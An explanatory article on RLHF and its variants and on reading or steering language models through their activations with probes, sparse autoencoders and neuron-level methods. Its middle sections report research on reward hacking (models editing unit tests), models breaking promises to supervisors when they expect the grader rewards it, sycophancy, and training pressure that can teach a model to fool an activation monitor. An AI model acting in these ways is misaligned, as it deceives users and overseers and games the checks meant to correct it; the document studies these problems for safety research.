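# Steering and monitoring language models through their internal state, alone and combined with RLHF

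## What is RLHF, and what is a model's internal state?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that it is now one of several stages in training large models.

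RLHF trains a model using a reward based on the text it produces. Other methods use the numbers the model computes while producing that text. Engineers can read these numbers to monitor the model, or change them while it runs to steer it, and neither requires a reward. Researchers have begun to combine the two approaches, hoping to use internal measurements to catch or correct failures that remain after RLHF.

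### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a form that later work on model internals has largely adopted. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's vector on its own. A final step turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

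No layer replaces the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in:

state after layer L = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, also called a hidden or internal state. A 1,000-token conversation in a 96-layer model therefore produces 96,000 activations. Each activation has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

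Because every layer communicates through the same sum, whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Steering is possible because an engineer can add a vector to this sum in the same way. The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space that represent a concept, and train small classifiers, called probes, to detect them. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be hard. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a lot of information has to share relatively few dimensions.

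Training, including RLHF, sets a model's parameters, called weights. The weights stay fixed when the model is in use, but the model computes new activations for each text.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because it was trained to imitate example answers. People then choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to give any answer a single number, its reward. The reward model is normally a language model too, with a small linear layer that converts the activation at the last token into the reward.

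The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. From the difference of 1, the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and a larger update moves the two scores closer together. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

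In the last stage the language model samples complete answers, or rollouts, for a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely. Left alone, this process can drag the model a long way from the sensible text it started with, so most implementations subtract a KL penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

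The reference model is usually a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the trained model's own outputs. An answer that has become four times as likely contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, this reduces a reward of 2.0 by 0.14, to 1.86. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

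### GRPO, DPO and automatic tests

A raw reward says little until one knows what the model would normally have earned on that prompt. The difference between the two is the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of early RLHF, estimates it with an additional copy of the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, dispenses with the copy. It samples several rollouts for one prompt and compares them with each other:

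advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 1.0. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.61. (Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size; *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula used here.) Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. GRPO raises the probability of every token in the first rollout and lowers it for the last two. The second rollout has no effect, although its reward was positive, because that reward equals the mean. Adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change the advantages. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

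GRPO can use a reward model, but it is best known for its use with automatic tests. In this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If one rollout in four passes, its advantage is +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Because people don't judge the answers, the usual labelling errors disappear. However, the method covers only tasks with checkable answers, and a test can be incomplete. The GRPO formula normally includes a KL penalty, but many implementations set it to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

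Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but drops both the reward model and the sampling, training directly on the stored pairs. For each pair, it calculates how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference model, then subtracts the same quantity for the rejected answer. The scaled difference replaces the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

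### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

A reward stands in for what people want but may not match it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, as when a coding model edits the unit tests so that they pass. Overoptimisation is the broader pattern in which the measured reward keeps rising while real quality levels off or drops. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than short ones.

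Making RLHF more robust can mean helping the intended behaviour withstand any of three problems. The first is flawed human labels, because raters make mistakes, disagree, or prefer flattery. The second is pressure to maximise an imperfect reward, which leads to reward hacking. The third is unusual inputs, such as a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals. A method can help with one of these problems and do nothing for the other two.

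The classic measurements of pressure on an imperfect reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the experimenters optimised GPT-3-type language models against the proxies. Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

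best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss (this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty). Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

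Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold reward would rise less than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violates those assumptions or some other mechanism is at work, such as the proxy being systematically wrong about certain kinds of answers. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early, and gave no more gold reward at a given KL than training without it. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance.

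These experiments used models several generations old and left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) answer this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data, because a larger budget risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When labels were free of noise, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak reward. It implies steeply diminishing returns, since a 500-fold increase in data raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

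They also made the labels noisy by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. The same law fitted slightly less closely, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted marginally better. This is some reassurance about random labeling errors, which average out over many comparisons, but a preference for flattery shared by the labelers would not average out. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one by reinforcement learning.

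DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Someone with a better measure of quality can recognise overoptimisation from a model's bad output. It is harder to detect a model whose output is good for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), present a test for this, developed at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from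 reward hacking, because a model may have learned a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeking model may also behave impeccably as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

That last possibility is why watching ordinary behaviour does not settle the matter. The researchers instead changed the beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy got the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

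grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the grader disfavours it

Setting the grader against users matters, because a model that reads only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users share it.

They applied the test to four checkpoints from one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little, so the growth was not simply due to later checkpoints learning the documents better. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task.

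| Share of promises broken | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to hack its tests raised its average grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, only from 2 to 15 points.

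It is uncertain how far this applies to RLHF. The growth over training comes from a single run, the tasks were mostly short programming tasks, and the documents described an automatic code grader, not a model of human preferences. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have unmeasured side effects. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to favour a known party. The method identified the right party on short Python tasks, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

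Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.8 that gives a reason to look at activations. A monitor of activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

### How to score a detector

A monitor of this kind gives each output a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad:

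| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common bad outputs are. In the table, 80 of 125 flags are correct. If only 1 output in 100 were bad, the same monitor would raise 575 flags per 10,000 outputs, and 495 of them would be false alarms.

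Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also wrongly flags more good ones. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the monitor's performance. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most bad outputs at the very low false positive rates that a system with millions of users would need.

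## How do internal controllers and monitors differ from reward-model training?

RLHF changes a model's weights, steering changes its activations, and a monitor changes neither. With x for a prompt, y for an answer, h for an activation, and v and w for directions, the three methods are:

RLHF: find the weights that maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

steering: h′ = h + αv

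monitoring: score = σ(w · h + b)

E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The controller sets α, the strength of steering. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant.

The same direction can be used for both steering and monitoring. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, collected activations for true and false statements about cities, translations and other topics, then found a direction by subtracting the false average from the true average. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones would give the direction (2, −1). To monitor an activation of (1, 1), the probe computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which σ converts to 0.73, and leaves the activation unchanged. Steering adds the direction to the activation, giving (3, 0), which the same probe would score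 above 0.99. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this kind of steering could flip the output between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

In RLHF, the KL penalty limits side effects, and steering needs a similar limit. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proposes capping both the average squared length of the added vectors and the change in outputs on unrelated prompts. Capping length alone would not be enough, because a short vector in a sensitive direction can change the text substantially.

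| | RLHF with a reward model | Steering | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Nothing, until someone acts on the score |
| When | Before release | While the model writes | While the model writes, or later from stored activations |
| Who specifies the target | Raters, through their comparisons | Whoever picks the contrasting examples | Whoever labels the examples and sets the threshold |
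| Data | Usually thousands of comparisons or more | Often a few hundred contrasting pairs | A few hundred to several hundred thousand labelled texts |
| How to undo it | Go back to earlier weights | Set α to zero | Switch it off |
| Typical failures | Overoptimisation, errors that raters share, lower scores on other tasks | Too little effect, or damaged text and side effects | Missed cases and false alarms |

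Internal methods often need less data than preference training, but not always. According to *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), contrastive activation addition, a common way to build steering vectors, uses hundreds of pairs. But in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used 561,808 labelled comments for a toxicity probe, while their DPO run against toxicity converged after about 6,000 pairs. The drop in scores on other tasks is called the alignment tax. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which PPO training lowered results on some public language tests, and mixing in ordinary pre-training updates recovered part of the loss.

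Steering can also use human preferences. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) picks a steering direction by comparing candidates with the average activation for answers people preferred. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* trains the steering vector by preference optimisation.

*MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as an approximate form of steering. The model's final step scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state h with that token's vector, say a for token A and b for token B. The log-odds of A over B, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, equal h · (a − b). Adding α(a − b) to h therefore raises the log-odds by α times the squared length of a − b. DPO also raises the log-odds of preferred text, so for a small change its effect on h resembles adding a scaled direction. The resemblance is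 close only for one choice between two tokens. A whole answer involves hundreds of such choices, and DPO's new weights can change h differently for each prompt, while a fixed vector adds the same change every time.

### One false claim, three methods

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user's false claim, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Under RLHF, the result depends on the raters. Say the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and correcting the user 80% of the time, and the raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer then earns 0.2 more reward. The RLHF objective has an exact optimum, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses to derive DPO:

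optimal probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the correction by e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. The raters' slight preference for agreement has become a strong tendency in the model, even though the reward model reproduced their preferences perfectly. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, agreement would have dropped to about 3%.

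The evidence from real models is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy strengthen after RLHF, but that the evidence is mostly observational and rarely separates the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the output probabilities of 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right") was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one, but it appeared as soon as models had learned to imitate example answers, before any preference training. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu-3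 family and increased it in the OLMo-2 family.

Yao and colleagues also show that outputs can be misleading about how much a user's claim influences a model. The model changes its answer only if the claim shifts the log-odds toward the alternative by more than the original answer's lead. A shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the leads by roughly two to twenty, so a model could change fewer answers even if the claim influenced it just as much.

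To steer the model instead, an engineer would compare activations on prompts where the user is wrong with activations on prompts where the user is right. Engineers can easily misjudge what the resulting direction does. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) built a "sycophancy direction" this way from 200 pairs of trivia prompts. Removing it made sycophancy worse. In Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, agreement with false claims rose from 10.5% to 100%. The direction evidently carried a signal that the claim was wrong, and without that signal the model agreed with the user.

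A monitor would read the same signal and flag cases where it is strong but the model still agrees with the user. The user would still get the false answer unless a person or another program stepped in. Pandey found evidence for the signal in twelve open-weight models. The attention heads (parallel units in a layer's attention mechanism) that responded most to false statements on their own overlapped by 40 to 87% with those that responded most to a user's false claim. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated facts changed only from 69% to 70%. The signal works less well for monitoring. Probes built on sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models but only 0.61 in a fourth, and Pandey thinks a monitor in real use would need about 0.9 at a low false positive rate.

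### What preference training leaves inside

Comparisons of models before and after preference training suggest that many signals like this one survive. Without them, internal methods would have little to add to an RLHF-trained model.

Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, after identifying vectors in the MLP weights that push the model towards insults and swear words. DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but those vectors hardly changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the model had shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate those vectors. The researchers then multiplied seven of the weight vectors that detect those regions by ten, which brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

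Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that part of that explanation was wrong. Setting the original model's toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO and the others contributed more, leaving a modest net reduction. The weights did stay nearly the same, as Lee and colleagues had reported.

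This spread-out effect may explain why simple steering reduced toxicity less than DPO did. When Yang and colleagues subtracted one toxicity direction in the last layer, toxicity scores fell from about 0.5 to between 0.26 and 0.35, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 for DPO. Editing the activations of many neurons at once reduced toxicity more than DPO in all four models, but somewhat worsened a measure of text quality.

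Preference training can also leave parts of a model hindering the preferred behaviour. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B questions with text that contradicted what the model had learned in pre-training. The preferred behaviour was to follow the text. They switched off the attention part of each of the 32 layers in turn to see whether it helped or hindered this behaviour. In 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer clearly helped and another clearly hindered. DPO changed these effects substantially, and 8 layers on average switched between helping and hindering, but 11 still hindered the preferred answer.

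They then trained small controllers, with 256 to 16,384 parameters, to adjust activations at a few such places. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J, an older open model, beat human-written summaries 44% of the time before any preference training. This rose to 62% with either DPO or a controller, and to 69% with both. A single metric could hide failures of steering. On the questions with contradictory text, a controller acting at every token got Llama-3-8B to mention the right answer 82% of the time, but the output never exactly matched the requested answer. With DPO, the model mentioned the right answer 89% of the time and matched it exactly 44% of the time. With a controller acting only on the prompt, the figures were 83% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues did not give the methods equal data or computing power, so these results do not show which method is better.

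Some directions survive training better than others. Du and colleagues applied a truthfulness probe built for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the instruction-tuned version. Its accuracy on six topics was within 4 percentage points of a probe built for the tuned version. The direction for refusing harmful requests did not carry over. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction instead left them at 95%.

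The sycophancy signal also persisted when post-training changed. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but new post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but Pandey found that removing the direction raised it by 27 points in Llama-3.3, compared with 10.5 in Llama-3.1. Meta changed all of its post-training at once, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Pandey therefore ran DPO on two smaller models with 1,000 preference pairs that favoured correcting the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while the probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03.

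This suggests that a truthfulness monitor may keep working after preference training, whereas a steering vector for refusal needs rebuilding, and that unusual inputs might revive a behaviour that training has only suppressed. However, most of the direct evidence concerns DPO rather than reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe to help generate the toxic examples for DPO, but none of these experiments penalised a model during training based on a probe's reading of its activations. A signal that survives when training does not target it may still disappear if training rewards the model for avoiding it.

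### How far a signal can enter training

An internal signal can have anything from no influence on training to full control of it:

| Use of the signal | What it changes | Effect on the weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | A log or a warning | None |
| Steer the released model | Activations | None |
| Choose outputs for expert review | Which outputs get better labels | Indirect, through the reward model |
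| Penalise or screen rollouts | Some rewards, or which rollouts count | Direct |
| Serve as the reward | The goal of training | Direct |

Under GRPO, penalising a false answer discourages it, while screening only keeps it out of training. Suppose again that four rollouts have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and that the highest-reward one confirms that Sydney is the capital. Without a monitor, the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training reinforces the false answer. If a monitor flags it and a penalty subtracts 2.0 from its reward, the advantages become −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0, and training discourages it. Screening instead drops the false answer before GRPO calculates the group's mean. The other three rollouts then get +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the false answer is neither encouraged nor discouraged. Either way, training now reinforces the second rollout, which had no effect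 without the monitor.

A system whose monitor affects training is no longer "non-reward-based", even if nobody has changed the reward model. A workable test is whether a different monitor score, with all else equal, would have changed the weight update. Screening meets this test. Expert review meets it indirectly, because errors that the monitor misses keep their ordinary labels, and the reward model learns from those labels. Steering meets it if engineers steer the model while it samples training rollouts, but not if they steer it only after release. Whether a probe counts as non-reward-based therefore depends on how it is used.

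The distinction matters because training exploits whatever affects the update. If rollouts get more reward when the monitor's score is low, training favours any change that lowers the score, whether that is a more honest answer or an activation that the probe misclassifies. Read-only monitors are much safer but not immune, because developers who keep discarding checkpoints until one raises few flags are also selecting for a low score, though far more weakly.

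### Does a simple probe leave less room for spurious solutions?

Using an internal signal as the reward exposes it to the most pressure, but *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it might still hold up better than a conventional reward model. A limited set of labels fits many rules. If the more accurate answer was usually also the longer one, the labels fit both "prefer accuracy" and "prefer length", and a large reward model is flexible enough to learn either. A small probe on a frozen model can only combine features the model already computes, and only in a few ways, so it should have fewer spurious rules available and need fewer labels.

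A linear probe is less flexible than a fully trained reward model. A probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable parameters, while full training of a 7-billion-parameter reward model adjusts all 7 billion. Both usually end in the same kind of simple layer, but training the probe cannot change the layers underneath.

Even so, a linear probe with 4,097 parameters can normally fit any labelling of 400 examples perfectly, and in infinitely many ways. Taking the difference between the two groups' averages gives a single direction instead, but that direction includes everything else that differs between the groups. If the false statements in the data are also longer, length becomes part of the "truth" direction. When Lee and colleagues broke their toxic vectors down into main components, one consisted largely of sexual and gendered words, which they traced to the dataset and the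 model.

Tests on new topics give the argument some support. Du and colleagues built truthfulness probes from five datasets and tested them on a sixth. On the base Llama model, accuracy ranged from 77% on general facts to 97% on translations and animal classes. A probe that relied on quirks of one topic would have done worse. Still, the probes misjudged almost one in four statements of general fact, even though the statements were short and unambiguous.

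However, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under optimisation, which would be surprising if flexibility were the main problem. Larger models also have better features, so feature quality may matter more than the simplicity of whatever reads the features. One could test this by training a probe and a full reward model from the same base model and labels, optimising against each, and checking the results with a better measure.

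In their main comparison, Prasad and colleagues chose among 256 attempts by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, at correcting its own factual errors, using either probes or the model's own written ratings. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information that its ratings don't reflect, but the comparison doesn't show how a trained reward model would have done. The probes were also more complex than linear probes because they used attention to combine information across tokens. They were trained on labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they could inherit its mistakes.

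A probe's simplicity limits what it can learn from its labels, but a model trained against the probe can still exploit it. A linear probe's score keeps rising as an activation moves along the probe's direction, whether or not the answer improves. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new answers, so that the model in training could raise its score only by changing its text. In their runs, the trained model learned to correct errors rather than fool the probe, though they accept that further optimisation could change this.

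## Which signals can be read from a model without a reward?

A probe needs no reward, but it does need labels, and whoever writes the labels decides what it will detect. A probe trained on raters' mistakes will tend to repeat them, which is a problem if the aim is to correct for flawed human labels. Several other signals need neither a reward nor labels, but it can be hard to tell what they mean.

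| Signal | What someone has to supply | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Nothing | Uncertainty about the next token |
| Sample agreement | Repeated answers to one prompt | The share of answers that match |
| Single neuron | Nothing | A number per token |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Many unlabelled activations | A number per token |
| Jacobian lens | About 1,000 unlabelled texts | A ranked list of words |
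| Natural language autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations, plus summaries by another model to start from | A written description |
| Difference-of-means direction | Two contrasting sets of examples | A score per token |
| Trained probe | Labelled examples | A score per token |

Methods that start without labels usually need them later. A model with 8 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of neurons. To find one that detects lies, an engineer needs a description of what each neuron does, and then labeled examples of lies and honest answers to choose a threshold.

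Interest in these signals has grown because a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what it computes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason for a change of direction at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Entropy and agreement between samples

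The cheapest signal comes from the model's output probabilities. If p is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.25 and "The" 0.25. The entropy is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Part of that is only uncertainty about wording, since an answer that begins with "The" may well go on to name Canberra.

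Comparing whole answers avoids this problem. An engineer has the model answer the same prompt ten times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If eight name Canberra and two name Sydney, agreement is 0.8. The method requires ten answers instead of one, but it works on any model that engineers can query, even without access to its probabilities. They can check both signals on questions with known answers by computing the AUROC, which measures how well high entropy or low agreement separates wrong answers from right ones.

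Neither signal can expose a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that always names Sydney has near-zero entropy and perfect agreement. Post-training can also lower entropy without teaching the model anything, because it widens the lead of the preferred answer, as Yao and colleagues found. With two possible answers, raising the lead from 1 to 5 in log-odds lowers the entropy from 0.84 bits to 0.06. A threshold chosen before post-training might therefore flag almost nothing afterwards. Some training methods even use low entropy as the reward, which encourages confidence whether or not the answer is right.

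### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

The MLP neuron is the smallest unit inside the model with its own value. For each token, a neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The model computes that number anyway, so reading it takes no training.

Interpreting a single neuron's activation is harder than reading it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated word sequences. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and for some years many researchers thought they were too common for single neurons to be of much use.

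Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace neurons with features learned from unlabelled activations. An SAE converts an activation h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets weak features to zero, and training chooses the matrices W and constants b to minimise the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty for using many features at once. Because only a few features are active for any token, each is more likely to represent one thing. Another language model then describes each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. An engineer can use a feature as a detector by reading its value.

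SAEs can find features that nobody thought to look for, but they aren't necessarily the best detectors. A 2024 Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread compared bioweapons classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers built on raw activations. The feature-based classifiers were competitive and had advantages in a few situations, but raw activations were simpler to use and possibly the better choice where accuracy mattered most.

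In late 2026, several researchers again argued that individual neurons are interpretable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a monitor mostly has to distinguish between similar texts, such as advice on poisoning people and advice on food safety.

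The sparsity figures came from a single model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 compared with 37.9% in the smallest. But the number of neurons needed for each token grew about twentyfold, so there is more to read in a larger model.

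Polysemanticity may also look worse than it is if researchers only examine what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on unrelated prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

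### Turning activations into words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it directly. The logit lens gives poor results in early layers because the same information can lie along different directions there. The Jacobian lens therefore translates the activation first, using the matrix

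J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

This matrix, J, measures how a small change in the activation h changes the last-layer activations of the same and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens applies the final step to J × h and sorts the vocabulary by score.

Suppose that each activation has two numbers, that the final step scores "yes" by the first and "no" by the second, and that the layers between the middle layer and the final step swap the two. For a middle-layer activation of (0, 3), the logit lens ranks "no" first. The Jacobian lens swaps the numbers to get (3, 0) and ranks "yes" first, which is what the model is disposed to write.

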